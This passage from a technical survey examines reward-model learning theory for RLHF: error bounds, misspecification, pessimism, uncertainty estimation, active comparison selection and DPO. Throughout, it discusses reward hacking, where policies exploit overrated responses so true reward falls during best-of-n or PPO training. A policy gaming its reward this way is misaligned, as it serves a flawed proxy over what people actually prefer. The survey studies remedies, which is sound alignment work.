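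The result is more useful as a guide to choosing comparisons for small models. Chen and colleagues trained a reward network with 84 parameters for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using preferences derived from the simulator's own reward. After 100 comparisons, the network predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 random trajectories raised its accuracy to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen to increase the smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%.

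### Measuring predictions instead of parameters

If we care only about rewards, it doesn't matter that different parameters can produce the same ones. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan et al.) therefore bounds the error in predicted preferences, and the bound depends on the size of the class of candidate rewards instead of d.

The argument is simplest for a class of N candidates that includes the true reward. For a pair where people prefer A with probability p and a candidate predicts q, define the squared Hellinger distance

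h² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)).

This is zero when q = p and grows as they differ. Consider the ratio of the probability that the candidate gives to a person's choice to the probability that the true reward gives it. The expected square root of this ratio is exactly 1 − h². Over n independent comparisons these factors multiply to at most e^(−nh²), with h² now averaged over the pairs. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the candidate fits the data at least as well as the true reward is no more than that. Adding up these chances over N candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the MLE has h² ≤ log(N/δ)/n. Since (p − q)² is at most 2h², its root-mean-square error in predicted preferences is at most

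√( 2 log(N/δ) / n ).

The proof does not use the gradient or curvature of the reward. With a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and 99% confidence, the error is at most 1.9 percentage points. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace N, the number of candidates, with a bracketing number, which counts how many pairs of upper and lower functions are needed to enclose every candidate closely. For a linear reward, the logarithm of this number is of order d, up to a log factor, and their results recover those of Zhu and colleagues.

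Their policy guarantee again uses pessimism, with a reference distribution of responses in place of the reference vector. The confidence set contains every reward in the class whose log-likelihood comes within a fixed amount of the maximum, so it needs neither a feature map nor a covariance matrix. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of a target policy by at most a constant times

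C_target · κ · √( log(N/δ) / n ).

The coefficient C_target measures how large a candidate reward's error on the target policy's responses can be relative to its error on the compared pairs. As with pessimistic MLE, the data need to cover only the target policy. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the responses in the dataset as the reference. The reference scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the confidence set contains the true reward, the chosen policy is at least as good as the policy that produced those responses.

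This generality makes the constants much worse. A network with 6 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent 2^(96 billion) rewards, so guaranteeing a preference error of at most ten points with the bound above would take about 13 trillion comparisons. Counting every setting of the parameters is crude, and even for 4,096 weights at 16 bits it gives a nearly useless bound of 95 points with 100,000 comparisons. The factor κ, which converts preference errors into reward errors, is about 405 when rewards range from 0 to 6, so a preference error of 1.9 points could correspond to a reward error of 7.8.

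Zhan and colleagues say the method is also computationally hard in general, because it requires finding the best policy against the worst reward in the set. They suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty in practice. Chen and colleagues object that developers can't compute the coverage coefficient, because it depends on the unknown true reward.

### Rates for deep networks

Other researchers have calculated how fast the error shrinks when a neural network approximates a smooth reward. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, let the network grow with the dataset instead of assuming that a network of fixed size contains the true reward. Their error has two parts. A larger network can approximate the reward more closely, but it also has more freedom to fit the noise in people's choices. If the reward has smoothness β, roughly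 the number of times it can be differentiated, and takes d numbers as input, balancing the two parts gives a squared error of order

n^( −β/(d + 2β) ),

apart from log factors. With β = 2 and d = 10, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the squared error takes 128 times as many comparisons. With the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, it would take 2^2050 times as many. A linear reward needs only twice as many in either case.

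Sun and colleagues study a network that computes the reward from a fixed embedding of the prompt and response. They bound the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, capped so that one overconfident prediction can't make it infinite. The bound shrinks at least as fast as n^(−β/(β + d)), again apart from log factors. With β = 2 and d = 10, halving it takes at most 64 times as many comparisons, but that limit grows exponentially with d, which can be in the thousands. The theorem also requires training to come close to the lowest achievable loss, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

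These rates could be far too pessimistic for language models. If the hidden states lie near a low-dimensional surface, the relevant d might be much smaller than 4,096. Neither theorem assumes this, so neither explains why a reward model learns from 100,000 comparisons.

Luo and colleagues offer another explanation, that people often have clear preferences. If the best response to every prompt beats the alternatives by at least some margin, the greedy policy errs only on prompts where the estimated gap is wrong by more than that margin. The share of such prompts is at most the mean squared error of the gap divided by the squared margin, so the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to the mean squared error. Without a margin, their bound shrinks only like the cube root of the mean squared error. A direct argument gives the square root, because the greedy policy's loss on a prompt is at most the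 sum of the reward errors on the best response and the one it picks.

A simulation with ten-dimensional prompts and two possible responses replaced the preference probabilities on a share of the 16,384 training comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6. The policy's loss rose with that share, as the theory predicts. The paper describes InstructGPT's data as showing high consensus, but InstructGPT's contractors agreed on only 72.6% of comparisons. The margin condition could still hold, since it concerns the best response and not typical pairs.

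The policy guarantee also assumes a fixed list of responses. It treats the reward of each response as a separate function of the prompt, so comparisons of one response don't help estimate the reward of another. The bound includes a factor of one over the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, and this factor is at least (m − 1)/2 for a list of m responses. The guarantee is therefore better suited to choosing from a short list than to generating free text.

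### When no reward in the class is correct

Under misspecification, no candidate reward brings the KL term to zero on every pair. The MLE approaches the reward with the lowest average KL divergence, where each pair is weighted by how often people compared it. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves that for convex classes of bounded rewards, including linear ones, any candidate whose expected loss is close to the minimum is also close to this best fit on the compared pairs. More data therefore give a more precise estimate of the best fit, but that fit may be far from the true reward on other pairs.

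Suppose the only feature is the length x of a response, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The true rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so people like medium responses and dislike long ones. The reward model is θx. If people compare only lengths 0 and 1, they choose length 1 with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and θ̂ approaches 1 as the number of comparisons grows. The reward model then predicts the correct probabilities for these comparisons, but it gives length 2 a score of 2. The greedy policy picks length 2 and loses 1 − (−1) = 2 in true reward compared with length 1.

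Other mixtures of pairs lead to other slopes.

| Comparisons | Slope with unlimited data | Length chosen | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 1 only | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| 80% 0 with 1, 20% 1 with 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 2 |
| Half 0 with 1, half 1 with 2 | −0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 with 2 only | −2.00 | 0 | 1 |

No dataset leads to the best response, because a straight line is highest at one of its ends and the data only determine which end. When people compare length 1 with both of the other lengths, the slope stays positive until comparisons with length 2 make up about 38% of the total.

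Pessimistic MLE doesn't prevent this failure. Feature space has only one direction, and comparing lengths 0 and 1 measures it well. After 10,000 comparisons of that pair, a 95% confidence interval for θ runs from about 0.96 to 1.04. Every value in the interval ranks length 2 first, so the worst case over the interval does too. With length 1 as the reference and a penalty of two standard errors, pessimism typically picks length 1, the best response, as long as there are fewer than about 20 comparisons. With more data the penalty shrinks, and the policy switches to length 2, a bad response.

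A KL penalty can do better here because it doesn't depend on the fitted model's confidence. Suppose the reference policy produces responses of length 2 1% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two lengths. With θ̂ = 1 and β = 1, the trained policy produces length 2 4% of the time, and the true reward rises from 0.49 to 0.66. With β = 0.1, it produces length 2 almost every time, and the true reward falls to about −1.

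Pessimism helps again when the reward class is richer. If x² is added as a second feature, the reward 2.5x − 1.5x² matches the true reward exactly. Comparing lengths 0 and 1 then measures only the sum of the two weights, which doesn't determine the reward of length 2. The penalty for length 2 therefore becomes very large, and with enough comparisons the pessimistic policy picks length 1. The extra feature provides no information about length 2, but it lets the confidence set reflect that this information is missing. Adding features reduces approximation error, the distance between the true reward and the closest reward in the class, but it requires the data to cover more directions.

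Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO also weights each pair by how often people compared it, and that the resulting policy can reverse people's preferences or earn less reward than the policy before training. The paper contrasts this with two-stage RLHF, in which the average reward cannot decrease. As the length example shows, that guarantee depends on an accurate reward model.

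### Bounds that include approximation error

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the shortfall of the RLHF policy by the largest error in the estimated reward gap between any two responses, if the policy class is rich enough to optimise the learned reward. In the length example, the true gap between lengths 1 and 2 is 2 and the estimated gap is −1, so the bound is 3, and the actual loss is 2. The bound is informative only if the reward model is accurate on every pair of responses, including those that nobody compared. Latham and Moharrami similarly note that their certificate for the learned policy works with any bounded reward model if someone supplies a limit on its error for all responses.

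Having one accurate reward in the class doesn't mean that training will find it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for least-squares regression on numerical labels. Suppose some candidate is within ε of the truth everywhere, and the policy makes no response more than C times as common as it was in the training data. The fitted function's squared error on the policy's responses is then at most of order

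Cε² + C · log(N/δ)/n.

More data can remove only the second term. Amortila and colleagues also show that the first term can be as large as the bound allows, even with unlimited data and only two candidates.

For example, suppose one candidate is wrong by 0.1 on every response, while another is exactly right on 96% of the training data and wrong by just under 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Least squares picks the second because its mean squared error is slightly lower. If the policy then gives only responses from that 4%, C is 25 and the error is nearly 0.5, almost five times that of the rejected candidate.

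The proposed remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares two candidates only on the data points where their predictions differ by more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, these are the 4% of points where the second candidate is badly wrong, so its small advantage elsewhere no longer counts. With unlimited data, the squared error is of order ε², without the factor C. The method must compare each candidate with all the others. The theorem covers numerical labels, so it does not apply directly to reward models trained on comparisons.

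The remedy also assumes that some candidate is close to the truth on every response. Amortila and colleagues show that if a candidate is close only on average over the training data, any method that must return a function from the class can suffer the amplification. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a lower bound for reward learning that applies to every learner and depends on both coverage and approximation error. The proof uses many prompts where the better of two responses is hidden, so any learner must guess on some of them.

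For comparison data, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) splits the squared error in reward gaps into an approximation error, a term for misspecification and a term for imperfect fitting. It divides the last two by a measure of how well the comparisons connect the responses. Only the fitting term shrinks with more data. In the length example, no comparison connects length 2 to the other lengths, so this bound gives no guarantee.

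The remaining error matters more as the policy moves further from the reference policy. The inequality that Huang and colleagues used to justify a chi-squared penalty does not assume realizability, so it applies here. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, after shifting the scores to make the average error zero. The average error on the trained policy's responses is then at most e · √(C(π) − 1). For best-of-n sampling without tied scores, C(π) is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2.

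If the estimated rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, best-of-n sampling guarantees at least the following change in true reward.

| n | Gain in estimated reward | Guaranteed change, e = 0.1 | Guaranteed change, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.81 | −1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.01 | −7.9 |
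| 10,000 | 3.85 | −3.2 | −31.5 |

With e = 0.1, the guarantee is best at around n = 100 and disappears before n = 10,000. With e = 0.5, it holds only for small n. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall on exactly the responses that selection favours, so actual results can be much better. Developers can extend the guarantee to larger n by collecting more comparisons if e is mostly sampling error, but only a better reward model will help if it is mostly approximation error.

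## Do the theory's recommendations improve real language models?

According to the theory of linear rewards, developers using RLHF should lower reward estimates that the comparisons measure poorly, correct for responses that people rarely compared, and collect new comparisons in the directions the data cover worst. Researchers have tried all three changes on language models. If a method does better because it relies less on reward estimates for unfamiliar responses, that supports caution in general, which many theories recommend. The linear theory is more specific, in that it uses the covariance of feature differences to identify which reward estimates are unreliable. To support this part of the theory, a method that uses the covariance has to outperform methods that measure uncertainty in other ways.

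### Ensembles of reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach and cites examples from as early as 2017. Developers train several reward models with different random seeds, sometimes on resampled data, and treat disagreement between them as uncertainty. To save computation, some train only several small heads on one shared language model. In 2023 Eisenstein and colleagues found, as Yu, Wu and Block report in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. (Reward hacking means that a policy exploits responses the reward model overrates.)

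The linear case suggests one reason. The BTL loss is convex, so linear heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons reach the same weights in every direction the data measure. Their weights differ only in unmeasured directions, where each head keeps its initial values. In the four-response example, if the single comparison that tests flattery is misleading, every head learns to favour flattery and the ensemble shows no uncertainty about it.

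Resampling the data helps, because about 37% of the resampled datasets omit that comparison. Suppose the heads trained on those datasets give flattery a weight of zero. Across all heads, the flattering response with a worked example then scores about 0.96 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.66, while the best response scores 0.1. A penalty of more than about 1.3 standard deviations would make the policy choose the best response.

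Success with an ensemble supports only the general idea of caution, because ensembles don't use the data covariance and work with any kind of reward model.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Some methods come much closer to the theory's formula. They freeze a network, treat its last hidden state h as the feature vector, and calculate how precisely the comparisons determine the weights of the head. According to *RewardUQ*, they typically use the Laplace approximation, which describes the plausible weights by a normal distribution around the fitted ones. The uncertainty of a response's reward is then

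√( hᵀ H⁻¹ h ),

where H is the sum of p(1 − p) v vᵀ over the comparisons, plus a term for the weights' prior distribution. As before, v is the feature difference between the compared responses, and p is the predicted probability that people choose the first.

The penalty in pessimistic MLE has the same form, but it replaces every p(1 − p) with the worst-case value γ, so the Laplace version is much less conservative.

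*RewardUQ* gives each response its own confidence interval and treats a preference as uncertain if the two intervals overlap. The linear analysis implies that this can be misleading, because errors in the two rewards may cancel when one is subtracted from the other. In the four-response example, the rewards of both flattering responses are very uncertain after 10,000 comparisons, but the estimate of their difference is a hundred times more precise. Applying the formula directly to feature differences would account for this.

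*RewardUQ* found that a reward model's size and initialisation mattered most for its accuracy and calibration. The paper suggests that most earlier studies would have done better to start from models already tuned for reward modelling. This fits the evidence that linear heads work best on features that preference training has already shaped. However, the comparison did not measure the quality of policies trained with these reward models.

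*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses the linear formula to explain a penalty for policy training. If Δ is the error in the head's weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Δ · h ≥ −‖Δ‖_Σ · ‖h‖_{Σ⁻¹}.

Limiting the first norm therefore limits how far the true reward can fall below the estimate. The paper also subtracts a reference vector from h, as pessimistic MLE does. But here Σ is the feature covariance of the supervised model's responses, whereas in Zhu and colleagues' analysis it describes the differences between compared responses.

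This substitution changes which responses get the larger penalties. If the supervised model produces each of the four responses equally often and the reference vector is their average, every response gets the same penalty, so the penalty can't correct the misleading comparison on flattery. A covariance of ordinary responses identifies unusual features, but people may rarely have compared responses that differ in a common feature.

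Other methods do not use the linear formula. The reward model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. During training, the method measures a new response's uncertainty against recently stored distributions and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) predicts several quantiles of the reward and calibrates the resulting intervals on held-out data. The intervals are then used to stabilise GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Calibration is most informative about responses similar to the held-out ones, so the intervals may become less reliable as the policy starts to produce different responses.

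### A pessimistic reward without a KL penalty

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, ask whether a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model, samples 64 responses to each prompt and selects the highest-scoring one. It then lowers the scores of the selected responses relative to the scores of responses from a reference policy, while keeping the BTL loss on the human comparisons low. Repeating these steps lowers high scores that the comparisons do not support. The procedure resembles the game between a policy and an adversary that Liu and colleagues used to derive RPO, but without a KL penalty.

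The main experiment on the TL;DR summarisation data used Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, for both policies and reward models. Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a larger language model, judged each summary against one written by a person. The table shows how often the policy's summary won after PPO training, with the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
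|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Removing the KL penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one, which is strong evidence that PET corrected many of the overestimates PPO would otherwise have exploited. The policy trained with the pessimistic model was also far from the reference policy, so a large KL divergence does not by itself make a policy bad.

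The best results with the two reward models are nearly the same, 40.8% and 40.2%. Almost all the published win rates for summaries are multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be with 500 test posts. If there were 500, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so PET with no KL penalty did about as well as the usual recipe. Pessimism improved best-of-n sampling more clearly, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2% with n = 64.

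Xu and colleagues also trained policies with DPO and two methods derived from pessimism, RPO and χPO. They repeated the comparison on IMDB, where the policy continues a film review and the score is the likelihood that the result is positive.

| Method | TL;DR win rate | IMDB score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.6 | 89.6 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2 | 91.8 |
| DPO | 38.8 | 95.0 |
| RPO | 34.0 | 93.5 |
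| χPO | 39.2 | 92.8 |
| PPO with PET, no KL penalty | 40.8 | 98.3 |

PET did best on IMDB, where the training data were about a quarter of the usual size. The model that provided the preference labels also computed the final score, so the true reward was known. But this score measures only positive sentiment, so a policy could write monotonous praise without lowering its score. RPO and χPO did not consistently beat plain DPO on either task, so deriving a method from pessimism does not guarantee better results.

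The theorem behind PET only partly explains the experimental results. It assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, and it compares only policies that use best-of-n sampling. With n = 64, such a policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the one it samples from. PPO moved much further, and the theorem does not explain why the reward model remained usable there. Xu and colleagues also took the weight of the pessimistic term from earlier work on DPO instead of using the theorem's formula. PET does not use linear features or a covariance matrix, so its success supports pessimism in general, not the linear analysis.

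### Pessimism in best-of-n selection

Yu and colleagues apply pessimism when selecting among finished responses, without retraining the reward model. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's hidden features on typical responses from the language model. The prediction should be worse on unusual responses, so they subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward. They call this penalty caution, the opposite of the curiosity bonus that some reinforcement-learning methods use to reward novelty.

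In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 responses per problem, and a reward model called OASST scored them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). A response counted as right only if its final answer was correct. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K problems alone. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

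| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the best accuracy by about three points. On the other two datasets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response gave the highest accuracy. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward to the penalty raised accuracy at n = 512 by less than a point.

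Pessimism is meant to correct a useful reward estimate, and a response can be bad even when its reward is well measured. The penalty probably worked on its own here because the model's typical answers were correct more often than the ones the reward model favoured. Part of the gain may also come from answer format. On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, the penalty moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The 1.7% accuracy on BigBench-Hard, which includes many multiple-choice tasks, also suggests that the reward model often selected responses without a usable answer.

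The choice of features mattered. In a separate test of the penalty's strength on GSM8K, the best setting reached 81.0% accuracy at n = 512. Accuracy at the same strength was 74.9% when the predictor learned the outputs of a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's features. Predictors that reproduced the features more accurately were slightly worse at selecting responses, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. The prediction error is therefore a useful sign that a response is unfamiliar, but not a calibrated estimate of the error in its reward.

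Yu and colleagues support the method with an analysis of linear rewards. The features of the responses are normally distributed, and the true reward depends only on some directions in feature space. The learned reward is correct in those directions but also gives weight to irrelevant ones. If the true reward has standard deviation a and the error is independent with standard deviation b, the expected true reward of best-of-n sampling is

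a · M_n / √(1 + b²/a²),

where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. With a = b, best-of-n achieves 71% of the gain from perfect selection. Yu and colleagues prove that under further conditions the penalty recovers almost the whole gain when n is large.

However, Gao and colleagues had already shown that independent, normally distributed errors cannot make the expected true reward rise and then fall, which is the pattern the penalty is meant to prevent. If the errors were correlated with the true reward, the expected true reward could fall from the start, but it still could not rise and then fall. So the analysis proves that the penalty can improve selection under linear rewards, but it doesn't explain the GSM8K results.

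Yu and colleagues also discuss an earlier version of best-of-n that limits the chi-squared divergence from the original policy. They say it prevents the decline but is often too conservative to beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their own penalty can treat two equally rare responses differently, as pessimistic MLE does.

### Labels that follow the reward model

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), by the three researchers who proved the 2023 guarantees, proposes a practical remedy for rare comparisons. It illustrates the problem with three responses, or arms, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons between the first and second arms but only one between the first and third. Under the BTL model, the third arm wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, the MLE puts the third arm infinitely far above the first, and a greedy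 policy picks it and gets a reward of 0 instead of 1.

The failure resembles that of the four-response example, but here each arm has its own unbounded reward. Pessimistic MLE no longer works, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite estimate. When Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons with 10 or 20 arms, using only one random seed, it overfitted and overoptimised just as the plain MLE did. They suggest that unbounded rewards were the cause.

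Iterative Data Smoothing (IDS) alternates between two updates. It first trains the reward model for an epoch, which is one pass over the data. Then it moves each label towards the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · predicted probability.

Here β is the step size for labels, not the weight of a KL penalty. Suppose a person chose A over B, so the label starts at 1, and the model gives that choice a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch. With β = 0.7, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The next epoch trains the model towards a probability of 0.72 instead of 1, so the estimated gap is less likely to grow without limit.

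When people have compared two arms many times, each epoch of IDS moves the estimated gap between them a long way, so the gap reaches the right value before the labels change much. A single comparison barely moves the gap, so its label drifts towards one half first and the gap stays near zero. In the three-arm example, IDS therefore learns that the first arm beats the second and largely ignores the comparison with the third.

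This works only if training stops at the right time. Zhu and colleagues prove that the simplified equations for IDS have a single resting point, where the gap is zero and the label is one half. After enough epochs, the method would therefore erase even the well-measured preferences. Their accuracy guarantee requires β times the number of epochs to be much less than 1. Their language-model experiments used β = 0.7, which breaks this condition in the first epoch.

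Zhu and colleagues also use the rarely compared arm to explain why reward models overfit after one epoch. If all rewards start equal, a single gradient step gives each arm a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-arm example, that difference is about 460 for the first arm, about −460 for the second, and either 1 or −1 for the third, so the first arm ranks first even if it lost to the third. In that case, further training can raise the third arm's score relative to the first's until the third ranks higher. Stopping early therefore acts as a crude form of pessimism towards responses with few comparisons.

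But ranking responses by net wins can also put the wrong one first. A response that wins 60% of 1,000 comparisons has a net score of 200, while one that wins 95% of 100 has a net score of 90. An epoch of reward training also contains many gradient steps, not just one. Rare comparisons alone can't explain why shuffling the pairs made InstructGPT's reward model overfit within a single epoch.

For the neural-network tests, Zhu and colleagues used a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used its scores to relabel the comparisons by sampling from the BTL model. They then trained smaller reward models, with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. With ordinary training, the loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two epochs, while with IDS it kept falling until training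 converged.

They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter language model against the best version of each reward model. With ordinary reward models, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, but with IDS it continued to rise. The true reward was the score from the 6-billion-parameter reward model, so these results don't show whether people would have preferred the responses.

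The experiments support using softer labels. They are weaker evidence about rare comparisons, because IDS changes the labels of all comparisons and the main baseline used hard labels throughout. Moving every label a fixed distance towards one half would also have kept the reward gaps finite, so a comparison with that simpler method would show whether the adaptive labels matter. The results also do not test the covariance formula, because IDS does not use linear features and its theory treats each arm separately.

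### Choosing which responses to compare

Collecting better comparisons avoids some of the trade-offs of pessimism, because new data can show that an uncertain response is good. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) chooses comparisons by applying optimal experimental design, which statisticians have studied for decades, to the last-layer features of a reward model. Under a linear BTL reward, each comparison adds p(1 − p) v vᵀ to the Fisher information matrix. A D-optimal design chooses comparisons that maximise the determinant of this matrix, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the weights. A G-optimal design instead minimises the variance of the predictions.

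The formula favours pairs of responses with different features but similar rewards. For a single feature with a true weight of 1, a difference of 1 between two responses provides 0.20 units of information, and a difference of 2.4 provides 0.44. A difference of 5 provides only 0.17, because people choose the better response 99.3% of the time. Developers can use this part of the linear analysis most directly, because it requires only feature vectors and a rough estimate of the reward.

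*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) tests whether informative comparisons also lead to better policies. In its most controlled experiment, the true reward was known, the BTL model generated the labels, and DPO trained a policy over a fixed list of items. The reference policy strongly favoured some items, and the differences in reward were small. Comparing mainly the favoured items was ineffective, while choosing informative comparisons gave much better policies. A design based on an initial estimate of the reward did almost as well as one based on the true reward. These results support the mathematics of optimal design, but the experiment was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

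Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimal designs pursue the wrong goal. These designs reduce uncertainty about rewards even where the better response is already clear. If the confidence interval for a reward gap runs from 1 to 5, it is wide, but the first response is certainly better. An interval from −0.2 to 0.3 is narrow but leaves the order open. Their greedy method therefore chooses the pair with the largest value of

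(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward gap|.

The greedy method's proven advantage over a G-optimal rule can be large. Suppose each of d possible comparisons measures a different weight, and all the true weights are 1 except one, which is a small ε. A G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to get every preference right, while the greedy method needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

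Zhao and Jun report that their methods consistently improved on existing ones on real preference datasets, both in reward-model accuracy and in best-of-n sampling. If they are right, these gains support the use of linear features but count against the standard design criteria. Their goal also has a weakness, because it requires the correct order for every pair, including near-ties, where a policy that chooses wrongly loses almost nothing. PPO also depends on the sizes of reward gaps, not just the order of the rewards. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that the link between a better reward model and a better language model is still an open question.

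Choosing pairs based on earlier answers also creates a statistical problem, because the confidence bound, like Lemma 3.1, assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on people's answers. The method with the full guarantee solves this by collecting fresh labels for all the chosen pairs at the end, which roughly doubles the labeling cost of the main phase.

Some evidence for active selection comes from outside pairwise comparisons. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies models that judge individual steps of a solution. It compares continued training of one such model on 256,000 actively selected examples with continued training on 256,000 random examples from a pool of over a million. The same annotator labelled both sets. Active selection gave significantly better results on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. This supports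 collecting more informative labels, but the linear theory of comparisons does not cover labels for individual steps.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection when the compared responses came from the policy being trained. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The experiments used online DPO, which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, has a judge model label pairs of them, and trains on the result. The language models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, the data covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, and the judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to the GPT-5 family.

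This null result does not refute optimal design, because Oh and colleagues used a quite different selection rule. They first chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. Under the BTL model, people's choices on such pairs are the most predictable, so each label may provide little information. Zhao and Jun's greedy method would tend to avoid these pairs.

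The theory also gives a reason why random pairs should do well in online training. Fresh responses from the current policy already cover the directions in which it is moving, so careful selection has less to improve. Oh et al. offer a similar explanation. Optimal design should help most when labels are expensive and the comparisons come from a fixed dataset that covers some directions poorly.

Active selection did help one unstable model. When Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 across runs. Some of those runs had evidently collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The benefit was much smaller for the other models, and active selection did not consistently raise win rates.

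## Does accurate reward estimation explain why RLHF beats simpler training?

The guarantees for reward learning concern how close a learned reward is to the true one. They don't explain why developers use a reward model unless learning one leads to a better policy than fitting the policy directly to the same preference data. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits the policy directly, and with linear rewards it can return exactly the same policy as RLHF.

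### How DPO works

DPO starts from the formula for π_β, the policy that a KL penalty selects. Under that formula, the reward equals β log(π_β/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. This term cancels from the BTL formula, so the probability of a person's choice depends only on the policy. If y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one, DPO minimises the average over all comparisons of

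−log σ( β log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ).

This is the reward-model loss with the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), in place of a separate reward. Developers minimise it on a fixed dataset, without sampling responses.

In the earlier example where people chose a committed answer 70 times out of 100, RLHF estimates a reward gap of about 0.85. With β = 0.1, its KL-penalised policy multiplies the odds of committing by e^(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800. DPO reaches its lowest loss when the implied rewards differ by 0.85, which multiplies the odds by the same amount.

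Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that this agreement is general. If the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies imply, the policy class contains the optimal policies, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO return the same policy for any number of comparisons and any coverage. They also point out that neither training a reward model nor sampling from the policy adds information about people's preferences beyond what is in the comparisons.

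An error bound on the reward therefore can't explain an advantage over DPO by itself, because in this setting DPO inherits the same bound.

### Where each method has done better

InstructGPT's results don't bear on the comparison with DPO, which did not exist in 2022. Its 73.4% win rate was against supervised fine-tuning.

Later tests gave mixed results. The 2025 paper *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* collects several of them. Ivison and colleagues found in 2024 that PPO could beat DPO on the Tulu 2 models when it had a good reward model. Another group found that same year that RLHF beat DPO on Llama models in safety and programming tests when the reward signal was perfect. The original DPO paper had reported the opposite, but its PPO runs used a reward model that started from GPT-2 large and trained for only three epochs, which the 2025 paper describes as weak.

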